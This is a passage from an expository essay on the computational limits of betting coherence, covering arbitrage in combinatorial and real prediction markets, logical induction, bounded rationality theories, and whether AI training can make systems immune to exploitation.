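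These adjustments are fast, but they remove arbitrage only where prices violate an inequality on the list. Finding good inequalities can take ingenuity for each new type of bet. Kroer and colleagues add a slower step that can remove all the arbitrage. They describe the possible outcomes with an integer program, a set of linear constraints on variables that must be whole numbers. For example, each team must have exactly one win total, from zero to six, and Duke and Cornell can't both win five or more games, because they would meet in the fifth round.

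The program then looks for the nearest coherent prices, measuring distance so that the gap between the current prices and the nearest coherent ones equals the largest profit a trader could guarantee. It searches much as the 1988 procedure of Georgakopoulos and colleagues does, adding outcomes one at a time to a short list and using a solver to find each one. The solver may take exponential time, so the program can stop early. It changes prices only if the trade is certain not to lose money.

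Kroer and colleagues tested this by replaying 63,689 Predictalot bets in three markets. The first priced each variable independently, the second also enforced the inequalities, and the third added the solver. They measured accuracy by the logarithm of the price each market gave to the actual outcome. The two markets that removed arbitrage were much less sensitive to each trader's budget than the independent one, because a correction to one price carried over to related prices and could offset bad bets.

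The solver improved accuracy further, but only late in the tournament. Kroer and colleagues gave it 30 minutes for each full correction, and it first finished in time after 45 of the 63 games. From then on, the median improvement over the inequalities alone was 38% for the variables and 9% for the bets that people had bought. Over the whole tournament, the improvements were 3.3% and 2.2%. With 18 games left, a computer could list all 2^18 (about 262,000) possible outcomes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the solver can remove all the arbitrage from a market with 2^63 outcomes. Even at that size, though, the solver quickly worked out which bets the finished games had settled.

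### Parlays

A bet that several events will all happen is called a parlay, and each event in it is a leg. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) reports that parlays grew from under 3% of trading volume to about 22% in six months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. In one week of September 2026, traders made 11.4 million trades in 5.76 million different parlays. Neither Kalshi nor its competitor Polymarket has an automated market maker that prices all parlays together. Instead, a customer asks for a quote, and outside trading firms offer prices.

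In that week, 87% of parlay trades had at most 13 legs, few enough to handle each parlay separately. Moshrefi and colleagues propose a small market for each combination of legs, so the computation depends on the number of legs and not on the total number of events. Fully independent markets would pay repeatedly for the same information, so the design links them, and a trade on one leg also moves the price of every parlay that includes it. In a replay of the trades from 83 basketball games, independent markets lost $174,050 and the linked ones made $31.

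The linked prices can still contradict each other. Suppose A and B both cost $0.50, and a trader has set the market for the pair so that each event has an 80% chance of happening if the other does. Someone now buys A until its price reaches $0.80. The market for the pair then implies a price for B of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = $0.68. But B still costs $0.50 in its own market, because information passes only from single events to parlays. Moshrefi and colleagues prove limits on the operator's losses, but they assume informed traders who report their beliefs honestly, which a trader exploiting these gaps would not do.

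### What traders took from Polymarket

Polymarket matches traders with each other, so no single agent sets its prices, and the losses from inconsistent prices may fall on several people. For each possible result, it offers a YES contract, which pays $1 if the result happens, and a NO contract, which pays $1 if it doesn't. It groups mutually exclusive results, such as each candidate winning an election, into a single market, where exactly one must happen.

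In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for arbitrage in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025, which had 17,218 possible results in total. Comparing every pair of markets was impractical, so they compared only markets on the same topic with the same end date. They reduced large markets to the four most traded results plus "anything else". Then they gave a language model the possible results from two markets at a time and asked it to list which combinations could happen.

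For the American elections of November 2024, this meant 46,360 pairs of markets. The model classified 1,576 as related, and an automatic check found 374 that seemed to allow arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues read those and kept 13. Most of the rejected pairs had a looser connection, such as a market on who would win a swing state and another on who would win the presidency. They also searched outside this group and found no pairs that qualified.

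Traders made an estimated $40 million from arbitrage that year. About $10.6 million came from trades on a single result, such as buying both YES and NO for less than $1 in total. About $29 million came from trades that combined several results in the same market. The most profitable strategy, buying NO on several results, made $17.3 million. If three candidates are running and the NO contracts cost $0.60, $0.65 and $0.70, a trader can buy all three for $1.95 and collect $2, because two of the candidates must lose. Trades that combined different markets made only about $95,000, or roughly 0.2% of the total.

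So nearly all the profit came from checking whether a few prices added up to the right number. The remaining prices may still have been incoherent, because the search covered only pairs of markets. It would have missed an inconsistency like the one among A, B and C if each bet had been in its own market.

The $40 million may also include a good deal of ordinary speculation. Saguillo and colleagues grouped each trader's purchases over about an hour, during which prices could change, and allowed traders to leave out unlikely results. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, count a profit only if the trader bought a complete set of contracts within ten minutes, or bought NO contracts and exchanged them through Polymarket's conversion facility within about ten seconds. By this standard, traders made only $291,424 over the same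 period. Gebele and colleagues also leave out gaps between the YES and NO prices of a single result. In a week of data from May 2026, the YES and NO offers mirrored each other except for 20 isolated mismatches, which they attribute to errors in the data feed.

Polymarket's conversion facility seems to affect which mispricings remain. With three candidates, NO on A and NO on B together always pay the same as $1 plus YES on C. Polymarket lets traders exchange the two NO contracts for the dollar and the YES contract before the result is known, but not the reverse. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes of mispricing that traders could have exploited through this exchange, and 2,098 that would have needed the reverse. Traders can profit from some of those 2,098 by buying YES on every candidate for less than $1 in total, but their money is then tied up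 until the result. More than half of the episodes they timed lasted at least 50 minutes. Finding these opportunities takes very little computation, so tied-up capital is a more likely explanation for their persistence than computational difficulty.

Small arbitrage opportunities across markets also exist in basketball. A team that wins by two points or more has also won the game, so a bet on that margin should never cost more than a bet on the win. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) checked this relation in 8.59 million price snapshots and found 290 episodes that a trader could have exploited, mostly in the last minutes of play. The median return was about 1%, and so few contracts were on offer at those prices that a trader could invest only small sums.

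## Agents that need only resist exploiters with limited computing power

A bookmaker can guarantee a win if he knows one logical fact that the agent hasn't worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with raising this objection to Dutch book arguments in 1990. Eells, like Ian Hacking in 1967, called for weaker conditions that a reasoner with limited time could meet.

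Suppose a bookmaker picks two 300-digit primes at random, multiplies them, and shows the agent the product, N. He asks the agent to price bets that pay $1 if the smaller prime ends in a given digit. A prime that long must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The last digit of N doesn't rule out any of these. If N ends in 1, for example, the smaller prime could end in 3 and the larger in 7. The agent would know the answer if it could factor N, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor such a number in a reasonable time. So it prices each digit at $0.25. If the smaller prime ends in 7, the bookmaker, who knows this because he picked it, buys the bet on 7 and makes $0.75.

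The agent's prices allow a Dutch book by de Finetti's definition, even though the four prices add up to $1 and look consistent with each other. Arithmetic leaves only one logically possible world, in which the prime ends in 7, so the only coherent prices are $1 for 7 and nothing for the other digits. A bookmaker who had peeked at a coin could also be certain of winning, but that wouldn't be a Dutch book, because the coin could logically have landed the other way.

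To be safe from every bookmaker of this kind, the agent would have to know all the logical consequences of what it knows. For example, it would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Checking coherence is NP-hard even for simple claims about rain and trains, and no algorithm can do it for arithmetic as a whole.

One response is to apply the rules of probability only to connections the agent has already proved. The agent could then price each digit at $0.25, but it could also price 9 at $0.97 and the others at a cent each, because it has proved nothing that rules this out. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals leave open how an agent should set prices before it has a proof.

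### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues instead limit the exploiter's computing power. Every day, their agent posts prices for bets on all the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on a given day if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on the list so far true. Early on, there may be plausible worlds in which 1 + 1 isn't 2.

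A trader is a program that outputs a plan for each day n. The plan specifies how many bets to buy or sell at any prices the agent might post. It must be continuous, so a tiny change in prices changes the trades only slightly. The trader is efficiently computable if it outputs the plan for day n in time polynomial in n.

On each day, a trader's cash and bets have a value in every world that is plausible at the time. The trader exploits the agent if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means the trader risks a finite amount for a possible gain that grows without limit. An agent satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

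Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, and a trader buys one bet on it a day. If the theorem prover proves the sentence on day 11, the trader's largest possible loss is $5, which it reaches after ten days in the worlds where 1 + 1 isn't 2. The proof makes those worlds implausible, and the trader gains 50 cents a day in all the others.

This definition of exploitation is more lenient than one that requires a guaranteed loss, because the agent may lose any finite amount, but it is also stricter, because the trader's gains only have to be possible. Suppose the agent's price for a sentence that nobody can prove or refute sinks towards zero. A trader with $1 can buy one bet on the sentence when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than $1, but in worlds where the sentence is true, its holdings grow without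 limit. The agent therefore fails the criterion, even though nobody can be sure of profiting from the agent.

The criterion also rules out the computationally easy way to avoid Dutch books, being certain of one arbitrary world. Such an agent sets a price of zero on some sentences that nobody can refute, so a trader can accumulate bets on them for free.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm and prove that it satisfies the criterion. The construction starts with a method for setting prices against a single trader. Suppose the trader plans to buy 0.6 − p bets on a sentence priced at p dollars, where a negative number means selling. At a price of $0.60, it doesn't trade, so it can't win anything.

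With many sentences, the algorithm looks for prices that would stay the same if it raised the price of everything the trader would buy and lowered the price of everything it would sell. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the trader's plan is continuous. At those prices, if the trader trades at all, it buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, so its total gain stays below $1 however many days it trades.

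The agent has to resist infinitely many traders, so the algorithm combines them into a single firm and sets prices to limit the firm's profit. One trader's losses might then cancel out another's gains. To prevent this, the algorithm gives each trader a budget and scales down its trades so that it can't lose more than the budget in any plausible world. The budget a trader needs isn't known in advance, so the algorithm runs a copy of the trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. The kth trader joins on day k, and its copy with a budget of b dollars trades at 2^−(k+b) of full size.

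All the copies together can lose at most $2, since the sum of b · 2^−(k+b) over all k and b is 2. If a trader exploited the agent, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on the other copies, so the firm's total gain would also be unlimited. But the prices keep that total below $1, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the agent.

The same argument limits how much each trader can win after it joins. If the kth trader on the list never risks more than b dollars, its gain times 2^−(k+b), minus 2, must be less than 1, so it gains less than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. If the hundredth trader has a budget of $1, the limit is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars.

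The algorithm finds its prices by brute force, trying one set after another and checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences that the firm trades. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give an overall running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They say logical inductors aren't meant for practical use.

An agent that resists every polynomial-time trader must do more computation than any of them, so no cleverer algorithm could bring its running time down to a polynomial. If one did, a trader could also compute the agent's prices in polynomial time, before the agent posts them. The trader could then bet on the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents on day n", buying if the price is below 50 cents and selling otherwise. The bet pays $1 exactly when the price is below 50 cents, so the trader gains at least 50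 cents either way. If it waits for the theorem prover to settle each sentence before trading again, it never risks more than 50 cents, and its gains grow without limit.

### What a logical inductor learns, and how late

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent.

Some of the guarantees concern prices before they converge. Suppose a program can quickly write down a series of theorems whose proofs get increasingly long. A logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof won't appear until much later. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. For large n, the logical inductor prices "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" at nearly $1 by day n, long before anyone could finish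 running the program on that input.

A logical inductor's prices for the three separate outputs also eventually add up to about $1, even if it can't tell which output is right. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to respect any linear inequalities between sentences that a polynomial-time program can list, as long as the total stake in each inequality stays bounded. Local coherence, by contrast, covers only groups of a fixed size.

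When the agent can't work out the answers, it learns their frequencies. Suppose a tenth of some very distant digits of π are 7s, but no efficiently computable method, even one that uses the agent's own prices, can predict which ones. While the agent waits for a proof, its price for a bet that pays $1 if a given digit is a 7 approaches 10 cents.

None of these results bounds how long the learning takes. We can change a logical inductor's prices arbitrarily on any finite number of days and it will still be a logical inductor, so it could give away bets on every theorem for the first billion days.

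No computable rule can set a deadline for each theorem and each threshold below $1, after which the theorem's price stays above the threshold. Such a rule would let us decide whether a given sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no algorithm can do in general. We would search for a proof of the sentence while also searching for a threshold that its price hasn't passed by the deadline. One of the searches would succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence never approaches $1.

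### The bookmaker with private factors

The criterion's protection against the bookmaker who multiplied two primes depends on how he picks them. A trader is a fixed program whose only inputs are the agent's prices and the number of the day. If the bookmaker picks his primes with a fast program and a secret key, some trader on the list contains both, so it can compute the factors every day. A logical inductor would then learn to price the correct digit at nearly $1 without being given the key.

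It would do so only because the list of traders contains every possible key. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys of 128 bits, and the algorithm adds one trader a day.

If the bookmaker instead picks his primes by rolling dice, no fixed program reproduces his choices, and the criterion doesn't cover him. If he also uses longer primes each day, so that the theorem prover never catches up, he can keep winning 75 cents a day from an agent that prices each digit at a quarter, and the agent may still satisfy the criterion.

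The agent's reasoning doesn't seem to be at fault for this loss, since a quarter is a sensible price for someone who can't factor N. The bookmaker knows the factors because he made the number, not because he reasoned better than the agent. Gustafsson's condition that the trader mustn't know more than the agent would exclude him. The agent's best defence is to refuse bets on numbers made by the people it bets with.

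### From beliefs to decisions

Logical induction deals with prices, not choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to an agent that makes a series of decisions. Each time, the agent picks an option from a finite list and states an estimate of its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose one option pays 0.6 for certain and the other pays the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Bayesian decision theory tells the agent to compute the digit and take the bet if it is 1. An agent that can't compute the digit can't follow this advice, and most people would say that it should take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agent learns to do this when it faces a long series of such choices, where the bet at time t pays the binary digit of π in position 2^t.

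In their theory, a hypothesis is a program that recommends an option for each decision and promises a reward, which is rather like bidding for control of the choice. The agent considers all the hypotheses that run within some time limit, and it must meet two conditions:

- *No overestimation.* In the limit, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The total by which rewards fall short of promises in those tests must grow without limit.

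One hypothesis always recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. Because that promise always comes true, the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and from some point on its estimates must be at least 0.6. To avoid overestimating, it must then earn at least 0.6 on average. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, betting on them earns only 0.5 on average, so it has to take the sure option almost every time. If the sure option paid 0.4 instead, a hypothesis that recommended the bet and promised 0.49 would earn more on average than it promised, and the agent would have to learn to bet.

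Another hypothesis might recommend the bet and promise a reward of 0.9. The agent has to keep testing this hypothesis, but it can do so less and less often. If it tests on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it runs 20 tests in the first million days. It loses about 0.1 per test compared with taking the sure option. Its total loss is about 2, out of the roughly 600,000 it could have earned.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if some option always guarantees at least a certain reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. They conclude that it avoids Dutch books in the limit, but it can still lose an unlimited amount in total. Suppose that every day it can refuse a package of bets and get 0.5, or accept it and get 0.4 for certain. Some hypothesis recommends accepting and predicts a reward of 0.9. The agent must test this hypothesis infinitely often and loses 0.1 each time,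 so its total loss grows without limit even though its average loss per day falls to zero. A logical inductor can't lose money in this way to any efficiently computable trader, because the definition of exploitation uses the trader's total gains.

An agent with this weaker protection doesn't have to solve intractable problems. When it chooses from many menus at once, one hypothesis could use Camara's greedy rule, with a promised payoff slightly below the expected payoff it calculates. The agent would then have to do at least that well on average, but wouldn't have to find the best choice.

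The theory also covers an exploiter who can run the agent's program in advance. Suppose the agent can either take a guaranteed 0.5 or open a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5, and nothing if it opens the box. An agent that knew every logical fact would contradict itself here, because if it knew it would take the 0.5, it would also know the box was worth more. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.5, because the box is empty whenever the agent opens it.

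Like logical induction, this is a theory of long-run learning. It doesn't specify what odds an agent should offer today on an unsolved conjecture, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could.

### Sure losses that are hard to recognise

The weaker standard of coherence that Benavoli and colleagues propose involves no learning, so it applies from the first bet. They develop it further in *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence* (2019). Suppose an agent accepts gambles g_1 to g_m, each of which assigns a gain or a loss to every outcome. It should then also accept any combination of them with weights λ_i of zero or more. It faces a sure loss if, for some weights,

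−1 − Σ λ_i · g_i ≥ 0 for every outcome,

because that combination loses at least 1 whatever happens.

Checking whether an agent faces a sure loss requires determining whether a function is ever negative. That is NP-hard in general, even if the gambles are polynomials of limited degree. Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace "never negative" with membership in a smaller class of functions, which a computer can test in polynomial time. The agent counts as irrational only if this test detects its sure loss.

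For example, let x be the share of votes that a party will win, and suppose the agent accepts a gamble that pays x(1 − x) − 0.3 dollars. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 0.25, the agent is certain to lose at least 5 cents. One of the tests tries to write the loss as a sum of products of x and 1 − x without negative coefficients. Such a sum can't be negative, because x and 1 − x can't. With at most two factors in each product, the attempt fails:

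0.3 − x(1 − x) = 0.3x² − 0.4x(1 − x) + 0.3(1 − x)².

The middle coefficient is negative, so the agent counts as coherent under this test. But we can multiply the right-hand side by x + (1 − x), which equals 1, as often as we like. After five multiplications, each product has seven factors, and the coefficients (0.3, 1.1, 1.3, 0.5, 0.5, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.3) are all positive. A test that allows seven factors therefore detects the loss.

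For any fixed number of factors, a linear program can run the test in polynomial time. Allowing more factors catches more sure losses but takes more computation. With ten unknown shares instead of one, there are 231 products of up to two factors and 888,030 of up to seven.

Benavoli and colleagues developed this standard to explain quantum mechanics. They regard quantum mechanics as a theory of probability that meets the standard, but they accept that an observer with unlimited computing power would still see inconsistencies in the theory.

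A weakness of this standard for agents that bet is that an exploiter can profit from an agent's sure loss without recognising that the loss is sure. Suppose the clauses on a list contradict each other but no polynomial-time test reveals this. The agent that prices every clause at $1 then counts as coherent, yet a bookmaker can sell it every bet without risk. A logical inductor can't go on pricing unproved clauses at $1, because selling bets at that price is simple and carries no risk.

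Whether an agent that bets on the prime's last digit is irrational depends on what "recognise" means. If factoring is as hard as it seems, nobody who sees only N can find out in polynomial time that the agent is certain to lose, so the agent isn't irrational by this standard. But once the bookmaker reveals the primes, anyone can confirm the loss with one multiplication. If the standard instead counted every loss that has a short proof, the agent would be irrational, even though it had no practical way to find the proof.

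### Which exploiters to resist

The designer of a logical inductor can choose which traders it must resist. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their construction also works with traders that run in linear time, which gives a less capable agent that needs less computation. But the agent still needs more computing power than the traders it resists, so this approach suits a large system dealing with simple customers better than a small one dealing with a trading firm.

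Someone outside the chosen class may be able to exploit the agent very easily. Each day, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct sets prices for finitely many sentences and leaves all the others at zero. Anyone who finds an unpriced sentence whose denial is also unpriced can buy bets on both for nothing, and one of the two sentences must be true. A fixed program can't keep doing this, because the algorithm eventually takes the program's trading strategy into account when it sets prices, but a person who makes up long sentences at random isn't a fixed program and could do it every day.

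So this agent resists every polynomial-time trader even though its credences aren't coherent on any day. Its credences become coherent only in the limit, and the agent has to act before then. An agent needs coherent credences now to avoid exploitation only if its potential exploiters include people who know or can compute more than these traders.

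## Whether training can supply what calculation cannot

Developers usually train an AI system rather than give it a formula for ranking bundles or pricing bets. Training adjusts the numbers that govern the system's behaviour until it does well on a large supply of examples. This can take months on thousands of processors, and most of it is over before anyone offers the system a trade. Training might therefore build in good choices that the system would never have time to calculate on the spot.

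### Pressure towards coherence

In Bales's reconstruction, the argument that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility has two main premises. The first is that a trader can exploit any agent that violates an axiom of expected utility theory. This is false for the continuity axiom. The second is that artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI at least roughly as good as people at a wide range of intellectual work, won't be exploitable.

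The case for the second premise is that developers will put a great deal of effort into making such systems competent. They will work on the systems directly, keep the most capable and abandon the rest, and use AI to improve later AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should make exploitability rarer.

Bales accepts that training will make systems less exploitable, but he doubts that it will make them immune. Democracies face fierce economic and military competition, yet successive governments may prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X. He also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A more intelligent agent notices more distinctions, so it may have more preferences to keep consistent.

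Immunity also has to be worth the effort. As with Bales's company board, it brings little benefit unless a trader has the knowledge and the means to exploit the system. Developers could instead put the same effort into teaching the system about financial markets, which would protect it from better-informed investors.

A system that trains its successor may have another reason to pass on its preferences unchanged. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give the successor transitive preferences, it has to drop at least one of these. A successor that preferred A to C would pay to swap C for A, and the original system would regard this as paying for something worse.

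Bales accepts that maximising expected utility over a fine-grained description of the world is computationally intractable, but he notes that a system could use a coarser description or approximate the best choice. Or it could behave like a maximiser only in the situations it is most likely to meet, or in those where people are most likely to try to exploit it. He therefore defends the weaker claim that development will push AI towards resisting exploitation, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

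### People packing knapsacks

Evolution and experience have shaped human choices for a long time without making people good at hard problems. In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) use this to argue against Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. They say computational limits make Savage's axioms implausible for both people and machines.

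They argue partly that there are too many options to compare. Ten goods form 1,024 bundles, and a typical American supermarket stocks over 40,000 items. The number of options alone is weak evidence, because an agent can compare bundles as they come up, as Gustafsson's pocket calculator does. Their stronger argument is that many economic decisions resemble or contain the NP-hard knapsack problem.

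The experiment they rely on most comes from Murawski and Bossaerts's *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016). Participants had five minutes to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, choosing from 10 to 12 items. They could try different sets on a screen that added up the values and weights. They earned more the closer their answer was to the best one.

The researchers measured the difficulty of each knapsack by a number k, based on an algorithm by Sartaj Sahni. The algorithm puts every group of k items into the knapsack in turn, then fills the remaining space with items in order of value per unit of weight. The difficulty is the smallest k for which the algorithm finds the best packing.

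Bossaerts and colleagues give an example with ten items and a weight limit of 265. Packing by value per unit of weight from the start (k = 0) achieves a value of 322. Trying each item as the first one in (k = 1) raises this to 367. The best packing has three items and is worth 375. The algorithm finds it only if it starts with all three, so k is 3.

About 77% of participants solved the knapsacks with k = 0, but only about 7% solved those with k = 4. They put more effort into the harder knapsacks and still did worse, though they almost never used the full five minutes. They usually began by taking the items with the most value per unit of weight, and many later switched to something more like a systematic search.

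Because the screen showed the totals, participants could compare any two packings at a glance. They may well have had complete and transitive preferences over packings, but most couldn't find the one they would have liked best. So the experiment is evidence against the claim that people choose from large menus as if they were maximising, but not against the claim that they can rank options coherently once they see them.

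Later experiments found similar limits. Participants in *Not so smart?* (2023), a study of drugs people take to improve their thinking, solved 50.3% of their knapsack problems. Participants in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (2024) only had to say whether any packing reached a given value. They were right 78% of the time on average, with individual scores ranging from 48% to 95%. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

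*Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026), a review of two decades of such research, reports that people attempt hard problems, but not in the way rational decision theory prescribes. Their effort and success vary with the difficulty of the particular problem, as complexity theory would predict. But they don't seem to decide in advance how much effort a problem deserves, and early brain signals don't correlate with its difficulty. Bossaerts thinks people can gain a lot by sharing what they find, because they approach these problems in different ways. Some market designs appear to help them share it.

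Learning from random samples helps much less with these problems than with ordinary uncertainty. Bossaerts and colleagues compare two sets of ten securities that each pay $1 or nothing. In one set, chance decides which securities pay, and every round each security gives a signal that is right 70% of the time. After thirty rounds, an investor who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule has a good idea of which will pay. In the other set, a security pays if the corresponding item belongs in the best packing of the example knapsack, and the investor learns by trying random packings.

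There are 82 ways to fill that knapsack until nothing more fits. If each try has a 1 in 82 chance of finding the best, thirty tries will find it about 31% of the time. Bossaerts and colleagues say about 5%, which doesn't match those odds. Trying all 82 would certainly find it. An investor who updates on random packings may be perfectly coherent throughout, because coherence doesn't require her to learn quickly.

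### Acting as if

Defenders of expected utility theory often reply that people need only behave as if they did the calculations. The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compare people to birds, which can fly without knowing any aerodynamics. A trained AI system could likewise behave as if it maximised expected utility without calculating it.

van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, answer that intractability belongs to the problem itself, which they define by the correct output for every input. It doesn't depend on how an agent gets from one to the other. If an agent makes all the right choices by instinct, then its instincts have solved the hard problem. Bossaerts and colleagues make the same point and call the as-if reply "a false defense".

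Van Rooij and colleagues consider several meanings of "as if". One is that a physical process finds the answer without computing anything. The evidence didn't support one proposed example, that soap films could quickly find the shortest network connecting a set of points, which is an NP-hard problem. Another meaning is that the computation is unconscious or spread across many neurons. That makes no difference, because an ordinary computer can simulate such a process, so if the process were fast, the computer would have a fast algorithm too.

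The phrase could instead mean that people use shortcuts. But on some inputs, a shortcut does not give the best choice. To predict what someone will do on those inputs, one needs to know the shortcut, not the theory that she maximises.

The reading closest to training is that evolution or learning did the computation in advance. A method found this way would still have to run on each new problem, and no method is fast on all of them unless P = NP. Storing the answers instead would take an impossible amount of space, because a hundred items, each with a whole-number weight and value between 1 and 1,000, can form 10^600 different lists, even for a single weight limit.

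Besides a fast general method or a full table of answers, training might produce a fairly short set of notes that contains no individual answers but makes each new problem quick to solve. The assumption that P ≠ NP doesn't rule this out.

### Weights as advice

Some of Camara's theorems allow for advice, which means notes prepared beforehand. The notes can depend only on the size of the input, but preparing them can take any amount of time. The class P/poly contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with advice of polynomial length.

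Advice can make it possible to solve problems that no algorithm can solve alone. For example, a problem's answer might depend only on the length n of the input, and be yes if the nth computer program on some list eventually stops. No algorithm can answer this for every n, but one bit of advice for each length is enough.

A trained neural network is a series of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. After training, only the input changes, so the network is a fixed circuit for inputs of a given size. If the number of weights and the number of digits in each grow only polynomially with the size of the input, the weights can serve as the advice.

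If, for every number of items, some network of polynomial size always packed the knapsack perfectly, then every problem in NP would lie in P/poly. Complexity theorists think that some NP problems lie outside P/poly, partly because of a theorem that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1980. It applies to questions about games on large boards, such as whether you have a move such that, whatever your opponent replies, you have a further move that wins. Such questions seem to become harder in kind with every extra move. The theorem shows that if NP lay in P/poly, questions about any fixed number of moves would reduce to questions about one move and one reply.

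More data, longer training and better training methods can't overcome this limit, because the definition already allows unlimited preparation. Random choices don't help either, since for each input size one fixed list of random numbers works for every input. The conclusion also holds if a network writes out its reasoning or runs other programs before it answers, as long as the total number of steps stays polynomial.

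Camara's trilemma among tractability, coherence and a guaranteed share of the best payoff assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, so it also applies to trained networks. If a polynomial-size network makes coherent choices on every product menu, it can't also guarantee a fixed share of the best payoff for the goals that the theorem covers.

A real network might escape the theorem because its size is fixed, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as problems grow. With twelve items there are only 4,096 sets to try, so hardness barely matters. With a hundred items, nobody has proved that a network with a trillion weights couldn't always find the best packing. For problems in NP, the best proven lower bounds on the size of general circuits are only small multiples of the input length. Such a network's existence is doubtful, though, because every known method needs rapidly growing amounts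 of computation on the hardest inputs. Even if the network existed, it would protect the agent only up to a hundred items. Beyond that, the agent would have to decline to choose or go back to a shortcut.

### Finding good weights

Good weights are useful only if training can find them, and finding them may be intractable. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result about evolution. The paper considers theories on which evolution has given people quick methods that suit their surroundings, so they never solve hard problems.

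Their model has a set of situations, a set of possible actions, and a score for how good each action is in each situation. Evolution has to produce a method of choosing actions whose average score reaches some threshold, which may be far below the best possible score. The method must belong to a restricted class. One class consists of small collections of simple rules that ignore most of the available information, and another of large numbers of specialised modules that each use only a few features. A third consists of methods that balance the quality of decisions against the resources needed to make them.

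Finding a good enough member is NP-hard for all three classes. The proofs start from another NP-hard problem, which is to divide everyone in a group into trios when only certain trios are willing to work together.

By contrast, an agent that searches through every option and picks the best is easy to evolve, because the same short program works in every environment. But the agent takes far too long to act. Rich and colleagues conclude that the theories with quick methods have only moved the hard work from the agent to evolution. Evolution's randomness doesn't help, since random search faces the same limits. They suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that it tends to present solvable tasks.

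Training might also be intractable, because a developer is likewise searching for a network that acts quickly and scores well. But these proofs show only that no fast method succeeds for every possible set of situations and scores. A developer has to succeed with only one set, or a few, and those may be far from the hardest.

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that no tractable method can produce human-like AI by learning from examples. In their proof, a learner can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour, and must find a program, no longer than a given length K, that behaves appropriately more often than chance. If ten out of a hundred possible behaviours are appropriate in each situation, random guessing is right 10% of the time. The program only has to beat this by a margin that may shrink as the situations grow, but no faster than an inverse polynomial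 in their size n, such as 1/n². Michael Guerzhoy criticises the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024).

The proof uses an earlier result that a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The problem is to tell, given a source of examples, whether some short program fits them perfectly or no short program does much better than guessing. A learner that found a better-than-chance program whenever one existed would solve this problem, so no such learner can be fast.

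Guerzhoy objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the situations and behaviours are distributed. The distributions that are hard to learn from can be quite unlike human behaviour, so a method that fails on them might still learn from people. Repairing the proof would mean defining "human-like" precisely, showing that human behaviour is itself hard to learn, and accounting for the patterns that a particular learning system picks up most readily.

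The objection seems right. If the proof doesn't use any special feature of human behaviour, it should apply equally to examples of dark clouds followed by rain, which are easy to learn from. Language models also predict human writing far better than chance, although this doesn't strictly contradict a theorem about how difficulty grows with size.

### Inputs that an exploiter chooses

In their earlier paper, van Rooij and colleagues also propose a way to keep the as-if idea. An agent may normally face only a limited range of inputs, and a problem that is intractable in general can be tractable within that range. For those inputs, the agent behaves as if it were solving the general problem. They compare this to a bird that flies well in ordinary weather but not in an exceptional storm.

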